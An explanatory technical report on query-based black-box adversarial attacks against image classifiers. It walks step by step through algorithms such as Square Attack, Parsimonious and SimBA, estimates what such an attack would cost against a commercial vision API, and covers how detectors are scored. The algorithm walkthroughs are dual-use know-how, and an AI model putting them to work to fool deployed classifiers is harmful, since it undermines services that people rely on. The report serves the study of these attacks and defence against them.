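# Black-box adversarial attacks that change blocks of pixels, and how they can be detected

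## What is a query-based black-box attack?

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class it has learned, such as "cat" or "school bus". An adversarial attack alters a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the classifier, so they submit a picture, read the answer, change the picture and submit it again. Each submission and its answer make up one query. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users already have.

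### The search problem

The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, and the attacker works under a limit on its size, the perturbation budget ε. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, write the task as a constrained search. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that minimises the margin loss:

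L(x′) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

Once L(x′) falls below zero, a wrong class has the top score and the attacker can stop without finding the true minimum. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gap between the largest and second-largest probabilities, which equals L(x′) as long as the classifier still gives the correct label.

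Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into three classes, and the picture shows a cat. The attacker tries one small change after another, always starting from the best image so far, and keeps a change only if the margin loss falls.

| Query | Cat | Dog | Fox | Margin loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | starting point |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.42 | keep |
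| 3 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.43 | discard |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.26 | keep |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.46 | −0.02 | success |

The attacker discards the third image even though its cat score is lower, because the score of the closest rival label fell by more. The closest rival can also change during the attack, here from dog to fox. This doesn't matter in an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular label, so if the attacker had wanted "dog", the fifth query would have failed. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, so their query counts are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

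The budget depends on how one measures the size of a change. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A typical l∞ budget in tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is 0.05, or just under 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker may change every value in the picture by that much, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.98 can rise only to 1. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so all the changes count toward one limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues set it at 5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 budget of 5 allows a change of about 0.013 to each. The attacker could instead change 25 values across the whole range and leave the rest alone. Changing every value by 0.05 gives an l2 norm of about 19, nearly four times that budget, so we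 can infer little about an attack's success under one norm from its success rate under the other.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient of the loss on their own machine. The gradient measures how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change to each pixel value. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute classifier that resembles the target, uses its gradient to make an adversarial example, and submits that example to the target, hoping that the target makes the same mistake.

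The attacks in this report learn from the target's outputs. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the score or probability for each class. In a label-only attack, also called hard-label or decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted class. In the example above, a label-only attacker would have seen "cat" for all four images and had no reason to prefer the fourth to the first.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured how many queries targeted attacks needed against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with an l∞ budget of 0.05. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker could see all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The label-only attack needed so many because the attacker had to build a substitute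 for the missing score by submitting many randomly disturbed copies of each image and counting how often the target label came back. The success rate fell from 99.2% with all the probabilities to 90% with only the top label.

Those figures are from 2018, and label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. Attacks that see more of the service's output also don't always do better. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted existing methods to the intermediate case, where the service returns scores for only the top few classes. Their attack beat all previously published attacks for that case but still did worse than attacks that use only the label. They attribute such gaps partly to researchers concentrating on a few settings and leaving others nearly unstudied.

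Attackers can also combine approaches by using substitute models to choose which images to submit. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an untargeted attack that does this against Google's commercial image-labelling service. Using 20 substitute models, the attack changed the top label for 91% of 100 test images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. A fair comparison of query counts has to account for what each attacker already had, since another attack might need 2,900 queries but no substitutes.

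### Why queries are scarce

An attacker who can only query a model can still estimate its gradient. The simplest way is to raise one pixel value slightly and query, lower it slightly and query again, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between the two settings. This gives the slope for one value. Repeating it for all 150,528 values takes 301,056 queries, which is enough for only one step of gradient descent. For the larger images that Inception v3 accepts, *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calculates 536,406 queries per gradient, and some targeted attacks need hundreds of steps. The attack in *ZOO* uses fewer queries per step by updating only a few values at a time. Another way to save queries is to compare each raised value with one shared query of the unchanged image. *Prior Convictions* (2018) puts the Inception figure for this method at 268,204, which is half as many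 but still a lot for one gradient.

Commercial prices give a sense of scale. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 images, after a free first 1,000 each month. One full gradient for a 224 by 224 image would cost about $450. Google Cloud also limits customers to 1,800 label-detection requests per minute by default, so that gradient would take two hours and 47 minutes. A hundred steps would come to roughly $32,600, even with the volume discount, and would keep the connection busy for more than eleven days. All this is for one picture. (The real service returns only a short list of labels, so an actual attack on it would be harder still.)

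Attackers therefore stopped measuring every value. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to the whole image, query the model with the result, and average many such noise patterns, weighting each by the score it produced. This yields a rough gradient with a hundredth to a thousandth of the queries that earlier gradient-estimation methods needed. Random search, the procedure in the cat example, doesn't estimate a gradient and uses one query to test each proposed change. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimation does better when the aim is the smallest possible perturbation, while gradient-free methods tend to do better when the perturbation only has to stay within a fixed size limit, especially an l∞ one. Random search needs even fewer queries when the proposals change whole blocks of neighbouring pixels, for reasons the next section explains.

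According to NIST, recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. At Google's prices, that many queries are free within the monthly allowance and cost at most $1.50 beyond it, and they take at most about 33 seconds. Fees and rate limits therefore hardly deter anyone. An attacker still risks being noticed, because several hundred near-copies of one picture make an odd pattern in a service's logs that an operator may spot by comparing queries with one another.

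Some defenders try to increase the number of queries an attack needs. Javeri and colleagues slightly distort the probabilities the model returns, without changing the top label, so that the attacker's estimates point in the wrong direction and the attacker runs out of queries before succeeding.

### Scoring an attack

Papers usually report a success rate, which is the share of attacked images that the model mislabels within the query limit and the perturbation budget, along with the mean and median number of queries. The mean and median can be far apart. In one test in *Square Attack*, the mean was 31 queries and the median was 1, because most images needed only one query and a few needed many more, which raised the mean.

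Authors usually compute both figures over successful attacks only. This can make an attack that fails on every hard image look efficient, because the queries it used on those images aren't counted. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared their Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, which tries one wave pattern at a time. They ran both attacks on Inception v3 with an l2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

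| | Square Attack | SimBA-DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 7.1% | 35.5% |
| Mean queries, own successes | 1,100 | 651 |
| Mean queries, images solved by all three attacks tested | 352 | 647 |
| Mean queries, counting each failure as 10,000 | about 1,730 | about 3,970 |

On the images that every attack could solve, SimBA-DCT needs nearly twice as many queries on average as the Square Attack. The usual statistic, the mean over each attack's own successes, makes it appear to need 40% fewer. SimBA-DCT's mean barely changes between the two rows because the images it solved were mostly easy. The medians over each attack's own successes (385 queries for the Square Attack, 564 for SimBA-DCT) rank the two correctly but understate the gap.

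Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared seven general-purpose search algorithms and still averaged over successful runs only. In one ImageNet setting, an algorithm called INFO reached its first success after 1.0 rounds on average and a genetic algorithm after 4.5, where a round appears to mean a batch of 500 candidate images. But INFO succeeded on only 50% of the images, compared with 90% for the genetic algorithm. Zarzecki and Arabas do report success rates alongside the averages, and they call INFO "query-efficient but low-ceiling".

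Comparing numbers from different papers requires even more care. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tested an older attack called Bandits on Inception v3 with an l∞ budget of 0.05 and a 10,000-query limit, and found an 8.4% failure rate and a mean of 1,339 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 3.4% and 957 queries for the same attack, model, budget and limit. Different settings or images could explain the gap. Because results for the same attack can vary this much, a modest lead over a figure copied from another paper is weak evidence of a better attack.

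### Scoring a detector

A detector typically assigns each input a number and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of attack inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A measured true positive rate applies only to the attacks used in the test. NIST reports that the researchers Carlini and Wagner found ways around ten published detection methods, and an attacker who knows about a detector will probably look for a way around it.

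A detector with a seemingly low false positive rate may still be useless when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless images, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. Test sets are often half attacks and half harmless images, and on such a set 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms in the million-image case to be real.

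Real base rates for attacks are hard to find. NIST cites a commercial phishing detector that passed 4,600 uncertain samples to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 of those samples, or about 2%, as adversarial examples. At that rate, the detector above would raise 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, which an analyst could handle. But the phishing detector had already filtered those samples, so attacks must have been rarer in the traffic as a whole. The attackers had used plain cropping, masking and blurring rather than the kind of search described here. The base rate also depends on whether it is measured over queries or customers, because one query-based attack may submit hundreds of images. Attacks can therefore make up a larger share of queries than attackers do of customers.

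To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, papers report the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack input above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When attacks are rare, a detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. For example, if the grainiest 5% of harmless photographs score higher than every attack image, and every attack image scores higher than the other 95%, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector cannot flag any attack without also flagging that 5% of harmless photographs.

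## Why does changing blocks of pixels save queries?

In a block attack, the attacker changes a group of neighbouring pixels by the same amount and uses one query to learn whether the change helped. This saves queries because neighbouring pixels tend to push the classifier's scores in the same direction, so the attacker can choose one value for a whole block. Also, when the l∞ norm limits the perturbation, the best change to a pixel is usually the largest one allowed, so the attacker only needs to learn whether to raise or lower each block.

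### One value for many pixels

*Prior Convictions* took the true gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, replaced the values in each square tile with their average, and measured the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity stayed relatively high even with large tiles, so an attacker who knows only the average for each tile still knows roughly the gradient's direction.

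A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the attacker cuts it into 8 by 8 blocks and treats each colour channel separately, 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 unknowns remain. With 32 by 32 blocks, 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 remain. To measure one slope per unknown, the attacker queries the unchanged image once, then makes one query for each unknown. This takes 150,529 queries for single values, 2,353 for 8 by 8 blocks and 148 for 32 by 32 blocks.

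Changing a whole block at once is less effective when its pixels have gradients of opposite sign. If the gradients in a block are g₁ to gₙ, moving the whole block by ε changes the loss by about ε × |g₁ + … + gₙ|, while moving each pixel in its own best direction changes it by about ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). With gradients of 3, 2, 2 and −1, moving the block gives 6ε out of a possible 8ε. With 3, −3, 2 and −2, it gives zero, and more queries at that block size won't help.

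A white-box test in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) suggests how coarse a pattern can be before attacks start to fail. The attacker had the true gradient, so the test did not measure queries, but it could use only smooth patterns with a limited number of unknowns. With 2,352 unknowns, the attack succeeded on every image. It succeeded on 95.5% with 588 and on 56% with 147. The patterns were made of waves rather than blocks, but blocks 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide give the same numbers of unknowns. Even with 2,352 unknowns, the attack needed about 2.5 times the mean squared change that it needed with all 150,528.

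### Why the search can be over signs

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, explain the second regularity with a straight-line approximation. For a small perturbation δ, the margin loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , with every δᵢ between −ε and +ε.

Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can minimise the terms separately. The minimum is at δᵢ = −ε where the gradient gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = +ε where it is negative. The magnitude of gᵢ affects how much changing the pixel can reduce its term, but not which value of δᵢ is best.

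A real classifier's loss is curved, so this argument is only a guide. Moon and colleagues checked it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images, by running a standard white-box attack until it converged. Most of the pixel changes ended up at +ε or −ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. The argument depends on the l∞ norm, because an l2 limit lets the attacker make larger changes to the pixels that matter most.

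An attacker who searches over signs has no step size to tune. Each query is also a full-strength candidate that might fool the classifier, whereas the tiny test changes used to estimate a gradient hardly ever will. Not all the signs have to be right. *Prior Convictions* reports a test in which a random 20% of the signs were set correctly and the rest by coin toss, and a single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. But even 147 signs have about 1.8 × 10⁴⁴ combinations, so the attacker needs a sensible order for trying them.

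### Estimating a gradient on a coarse grid

ZOO, the first of these attacks, used coarse grids but not signs. Chen and colleagues searched for a noise image of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the 299 by 299 input of Inception v3, which cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. The enlargement interpolates between values, so each value controls a soft patch about nine pixels wide rather than a sharp-edged block.

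The attacker measures the slope for each value with the two-query method from the previous section, then moves the value downhill by a step that depends on running averages of its earlier slopes. The attacker keeps only those averages and the noise image from earlier queries. Chen and colleagues updated 128 values per round and fooled the classifier on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries per image.

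Even an untargeted attack on the 32 by 32 grid had failed on one image, a picture of a bagel. Chen and colleagues then tried to make the classifier call it a grand piano, refining the grid to 64 by 64 and later to 128 by 128, and concentrating on the regions that had changed most. The attack succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement, it had not succeeded by round 20,000. This is a single image, but it shows why later attacks also start with large blocks and move to smaller ones.

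The attack in *Prior Convictions*, known as Bandits, needs far fewer queries because the attacker never measures tiles one by one. They keep a running guess v of the whole gradient, with one value per tile. In each round they draw a random pattern u, query the image nudged along v + δu and again along v − δu, and update the guess:

v ← v + η × (loss₊ − loss₋) × u

Here loss₊ and loss₋ are the two measured losses, and η sets the step size. The loss rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label. The l∞ version uses a multiplicative update that keeps every value of v between −1 and 1. The image then takes a step along v, or along the signs of v under the l∞ norm. Carrying v forward makes sense because the gradient changes slowly during an attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive gradients.

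The researchers started from the random-noise method of Ilyas and colleagues, which makes a new estimate at every step, and added the two ideas one at a time. The query counts below are means over the images on which the random-noise method succeeded.

| | Failures, l∞ | Queries, l∞ | Failures, l2 | Queries, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| With a running guess | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
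| With a running guess and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Tiling alone reduced the number of queries by 42% under the l∞ norm and 59% under the l2 norm. It also cut failures by more than half under l∞ and by nearly half under l2. The full l∞ attack averaged 1,117 queries across all the images it attacked successfully.

### The Parsimonious attack by hand

Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious attack does not estimate gradients. It sets every block to either +ε or −ε and searches for the best set S of blocks to have at +ε. It first measures how much adding each block outside S would improve the attack, then adds blocks, best first, while the gain is positive. Next, it removes any blocks from S that would work better at −ε. Finally, it splits each block into four, gives each quarter its parent block's sign, and repeats the procedure on the finer grid.

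Measuring every block again after each addition would use too many queries, so the attacker keeps the old gains in a sorted list and re-measures only the block at the top. If that block's new gain is still higher than the next block's old gain, the attacker adds it to S.

This example uses a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels with an original margin loss of 0.30. The table shows, in hundredths, how much raising each pixel by ε lowers the margin loss. Lowering the pixel by ε raises the loss by the same amount. A real attacker can't see these numbers.

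| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Row 3 | −1 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
| Row 4 | −2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |

The attacker starts with four 2 by 2 blocks, all at −ε: A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right).

| Query | Blocks at +ε | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.26 |
| 2 | A | 0.10 |
| 3 | B | 0.42 |
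| 4 | C | 0.38 |
| 5 | D | 0.22 |
| 6 | A and D | 0.06 |
| 7 | A, C and D | 0.18 |

Block A gives the largest gain, so the attacker adds it to S first. The attacker then re-measures D with A included and keeps D too. C is the best of the remaining blocks, but adding it makes the margin loss worse, so the attacker stops adding blocks. Removing A or D would only recreate an image that the attacker has already tried. The margin loss is stuck at 0.06 because block D contains pixels that should move in opposite directions.

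The attacker now splits the blocks into 16 single pixels. It tests the eight at −ε (queries 8 to 15) and finds none that would do better at +ε. It then tests the eight at +ε (queries 16 to 23) and finds two that would do better at −ε, both in column 4 of block D. Switching the first to −ε brings the margin loss to exactly zero, which isn't quite low enough to change the label. Switching the second as well (query 24) brings it to −0.04, and the classifier gives the wrong label.

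Starting with single pixels would have taken 21 queries here, three fewer than starting with blocks. Blocks save queries when the coarse grid is enough by itself. If the original margin loss had been 0.20, the block attack would have succeeded at query 6, compared with query 19 for single pixels. On a full-sized image, blocks could save far more queries, and a coarse pass that fails adds few queries compared with testing 150,528 values.

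Moon and colleagues started with 192 blocks on Inception v3. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, they fooled the classifier on 98.5% of 10,000 images, with a mean of 722 queries and a median of 237. Testing each starting block once takes 192 queries, so half of the successful attacks can hardly have moved on to smaller blocks.

### When old gains mislead

Trusting old gains is safe only if the loss is submodular, which means that a block's gain never increases as S grows. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any block e outside B, the gain from adding e to A must be at least the gain from adding e to B. The 4 by 4 example satisfies this because each pixel's effect doesn't depend on the other pixels.

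Moon and colleagues show with a two-pixel example that classification losses can break the rule. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss ln(1 + e^(x₁+x₂)), and each pixel can be −1 or +1. With both at −1, the loss is 0.127. Raising one pixel to +1 increases the loss to 0.693, a gain of 0.566. Raising the other then increases it to 2.127, a gain of 1.434, which is larger because the first pixel has already been raised.

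This is a logistic function, not a measured network, but a neural network trained with the usual classification loss should behave similarly when it is confident. Its loss is nearly flat at first and becomes steeper as its confidence falls, so measuring a block's gain early can underestimate it. Two blocks may also help only when changed together, and an attacker who tests each one alone will reject both.

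If the loss is submodular and never negative, this kind of search is guaranteed to reach at least a third of the best possible value. The guarantee weakens as the loss departs further from submodularity, but in practice the departures seem mild. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding blocks greedily reached about the same loss as a white-box attack, and allowing removals as well did slightly better.

### Halving the list

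*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which also searches over signs but doesn't keep a list of gains. The attacker starts with a guess for every sign, flips all of them, and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. They then do the same with the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on. Between flips, they store only the best set of signs so far and its loss.

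Suppose every pixel matters equally and the attacker's first guess has the right signs for the first half of the list and the wrong signs for the second. Flipping every sign leaves the loss unchanged, so the attacker keeps the flip. Now only the first half is wrong, and flipping it makes every sign correct. This takes three queries, whereas flipping signs one at a time could take one query per sign, plus one for the first guess.

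The divisions follow the list of pixel values and not squares in the image. If the list runs row by row, a large piece is a horizontal strip. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly don't count this as using the structure of the image, and they suggest groups that follow its content as a possible improvement. (Later attacks go further and learn which regions to change.)

Even so, the early flips cause many errors. On an ImageNet classifier hardened against transfer attacks, with ε at 0.0625, 20 queries raised the error rate from 26.7% to 40.6%. By then the attacker had flipped no piece smaller than a sixteenth of the list. After 1,000 queries the error rate was 90.8%, and the attacker had flipped no piece smaller than a 512th.

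On the ordinary Inception v3, with ε at 0.05, SignHunter failed on 2% of images and averaged 579 queries per success, while Bandits failed on 7% and averaged 1,010. Under an l2 budget of 5, SignHunter failed more often than Bandits, on 23% of images compared with 11%. A sign search has to spread the l2 budget evenly across pixels, while Bandits can make larger changes on the pixels that matter more.

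### Waves instead of blocks

Attackers can also reduce the number of unknowns by building the perturbation from smooth waves. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad to fine. Guo and colleagues kept only the broadest waves in their white-box test. They also added random noise to 1,000 images and found that it fooled the classifier most often when it contained only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, and least often when its frequencies were unrestricted. Restricting existing black-box attacks to low frequencies reduced their query counts by a factor of two to four.

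*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, a very short attack algorithm that changes an image by single pixel values or by waves. The attacker picks a direction at random, adds a small step along it and keeps the step if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise they try the opposite step, and if that also fails, they move on to a new direction. The directions are perpendicular and the attacker never repeats one, so T steps of size 0.2 produce an l2 norm of at most 0.2 × √T. An l2 limit of 5 therefore allows 625 steps.

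Either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the probability for 98% of the wave directions, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions. The wave version, SimBA-DCT, needed a median of 582 queries on ImageNet, while the single-pixel version needed 944. SimBA-DCT also failed slightly more often, on 2.2% of images compared with 1.4% in untargeted attacks, and on 3.5% compared with none in targeted attacks, presumably because some images can only be attacked with finer detail than broad waves can supply. The waves gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, since a 32 by 32 picture has far fewer unknowns to remove.

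*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still calls SimBA a strong baseline. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) compared cosine waves with directions extracted from adversarial gradients and found them about equally good. This suggests that a well-tuned set of waves is close to the best that any single fixed set of directions can do, so better waves may not improve SimBA much.

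It is less clear that broad patterns are especially effective in themselves. Guo, Frank and Weinberger suggested that classifiers respond especially to low frequencies, because those carry most of an image's content. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found instead that restricting an attack to low frequencies doesn't generally make it stronger and mainly exploits weaknesses in defended models. But those tests used attacks that could compute gradients, on the target or on a substitute, so extra unknowns didn't require extra queries. An attacker who has to rely on queries still needs fewer of them when there are fewer unknowns, even if low frequencies aren't especially effective.

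Under the l∞ norm, a block pattern can change every pixel by the full ε, while a wave reaches ε only at its peaks. A single wave that varies in both directions has an average change of about 41% of its peak. The attacker could round the wave to +ε and −ε, but that would bring back the sharp edges of a block pattern. Waves don't have this disadvantage under the l2 norm, but the block-based Square Attack still failed far less often than SimBA-DCT in the l2 comparison described earlier. Square Attack can place its squares anywhere in the image, whereas an attacker on a fixed grid needs smaller blocks, and therefore more queries, whenever an important region straddles a boundary.

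## How does the Square Attack work?

In the Square Attack, the attacker tries one square at a time, with a random colour and a random position instead of one on a fixed grid. They keep the square if the margin loss falls, and store only the best image so far and its loss. This procedure is random search, which dates from 1963 and was used in the earlier cat example. In 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues added a good way of choosing which changes to try.

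### One query at a time

Under the l∞ norm, the attacker begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe they choose a random sign in each of the three colour channels and shift the whole column up or down by ε in that channel, so each stripe has one of eight colours. The first query tests the striped image. Every later query tests one square:

1. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
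2. Pick a position at random from all those where the square fits inside the image.
3. Pick a random sign for each colour channel, and add +2ε or −2ε to every value in the square in that channel.
4. Clip every value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1.
5. Query the model. Keep the new image if its margin loss is lower than the best so far, and stop if the loss is below zero.

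The step of 2ε lets a new square overwrite any earlier change to the pixels it covers. Suppose a pixel's original value was 0.40 and ε is 0.05, so that its current value is either 0.35 or 0.45. Adding 0.10 gives 0.45 or 0.55, and clipping reduces 0.55 to 0.45, so the pixel ends up ε above its original value in both cases. As in the Parsimonious attack, every candidate changes every pixel by the full ε, except where a pixel is too dark or too bright to move that far.

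A square 50 pixels wide fits in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions on a 224 by 224 image. With eight colours, that makes 245,000 possible proposals, whereas a fixed grid of 32-pixel blocks has only 49 positions. The attacker can also correct a mistake by painting over it later. SimBA can't do this because it never repeats a direction. Its success rate levels off once it has used up its l2 budget.

The drawback is that the attacker chooses squares without checking whether they will change the image. If a small square falls entirely within an area of one colour, there is a one in eight chance that it has the same colour and changes nothing. The published algorithm still uses a query on it.

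### From large squares to small ones

The schedule sets the fraction p of the image that each square covers. The attacker starts at p = 0.05 and halves it eight times over 10,000 queries. For an image 224 pixels wide, each square's side is 224 × √p pixels, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| From iteration | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| start | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
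| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

The attack starts with large squares, which make big changes, and moves to smaller ones that refine the pattern, much as a gradient-based optimiser shortens its steps. If the query limit is 5,000 instead of 10,000, each halving of the squares' area comes after half as many queries.

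Most attacks end long before the squares become small. Against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, the median successful attack takes 11 queries, so about half finish by the time the square's side first drops to 35 pixels. The mean is 73 queries, at which point the side is still 25 pixels. Squares with sides of 3 or 4 pixels matter only for the few images that withstand thousands of queries.

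The starting fraction is the only setting the attacker has to choose, and it needs little tuning. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50. The attack never failed with any of them, and the mean number of queries stayed below 140 and the median below 20. This is useful in practice because tuning the setting on the target would use extra queries.

### Moving the perturbation under the l2 norm

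An l2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes, so once the attacker reaches the limit, increasing the change in one place requires reducing it elsewhere.

In the l2 version, the attacker therefore picks two square windows of equal size at random, erases the perturbation in the second and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the first. For example, if the perturbation in one colour channel has an l2 norm of 0.6 in the first window and 0.8 in the second, and the windows don't overlap, the second window ends up with norm 0 and the first with √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. The sum of squares is unchanged, so the whole perturbation stays at the limit. If clipping to the range from 0 to 1 had earlier left some of the budget unused, the attacker adds that to the first window too, divided equally among the channels.

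In the first window, the attacker scales the old pattern to length 1, adds a new pattern of length 1 with a random sign, and rescales the sum to the available budget. The new pattern has a positive half and a negative half, each strongest at its centre and fading outwards. This shape suits the l2 norm because successful l2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes on a few pixels. The attack starts from a 5 by 5 arrangement of these patterns across the image. Its windows are larger than those in the l∞ version, initially covering 10% of the image, which makes them 71 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 image.

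On ResNet-50, the l2 attack takes 616 queries on average. Giving each value in the pattern its own random sign raises the average to 1,050 queries and the failure rate from 0.7% to 3.3%. The other choices matter much less. The attack averages 650 queries when the pattern has one centre instead of two, and between 655 and 696 with three other ways of starting the attack.

### Why squares?

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the square shape by looking at the first layer of a convolutional network, the most common kind of image classifier when they wrote. This layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each one. A perturbation can change a filter's output most when it covers every pixel under the filter. For a fixed number of changed pixels, the best shape is therefore the one that contains the whole filter at the most positions.

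An s by s filter fits inside an a by b rectangle of pixels in (a − s + 1) × (b − s + 1) positions. With 36 changed pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square allows 4 × 4 = 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle allows 2 × 7 = 14, a 3 by 12 rectangle allows 10, and a strip 2 pixels wide allows none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that when the number of pixels is a perfect square, no other shape made of that many whole pixels allows more positions than a square.

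The proof is correct, but it concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output, and the actual change can be smaller. To reach that maximum, the perturbation would have to match the sign of every weight in the filter, but the attack gives the whole square one sign in each channel. The weights of an edge-detecting filter typically add up to zero, so a uniform shift changes its output only along the square's border. Counting filter positions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

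The case for a single sign is stronger and follows from the regularity described in the previous section. Suppose the gradient has the same sign and size at every pixel of a 50 by 50 square. If the attacker moves all 2,500 pixels the same way, their combined effect is 2,500 times that of one pixel. If each pixel gets its own random sign, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically only about 40 times that of one pixel. About half of the uniform squares go the wrong way, but the attacker discards those.

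The attack also works on networks with unusual designs. It never failed against three networks with dilated filters, which skip pixels between the ones they read, and it took 48 to 86 queries on average.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a result about random search in general. If the loss is smooth and the random steps meet certain conditions, the expected size of the gradient at the best point visited shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T steps. The search therefore eventually reaches a point where the loss is almost flat, but this point may not be an adversarial example, because the loss can also be flat where the classifier is right.

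The proof assumes that there is no perturbation budget and that pixel values have no upper or lower limit. It also requires the random steps to make some progress, on average, along every possible direction, which the squares in the real attack don't do. For example, if the gradient has the same size at every pixel but its sign alternates like a checkerboard, the effects of the four pixels in any uniform 2 by 2 square cancel, so the square doesn't change the loss to a first approximation.

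The condition does hold for a variant in which every pixel in the square gets its own random sign, but that variant needs about twice as many queries on average. The uniform square is faster because neighbouring pixels usually need changes of the same sign to fool real classifiers. However, a loss function could exist for which they never do, so the guarantee fails and the evidence for the attack has to come from experiments.

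### Which parts save the queries?

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on ResNet-50 with ε at 0.05, changing one part of the attack at a time to separate the effects of shape, sign and starting pattern. Every version in the table below had a failure rate of 0.0%, so their query counts are directly comparable.

| Pixels changed | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
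|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | one per value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

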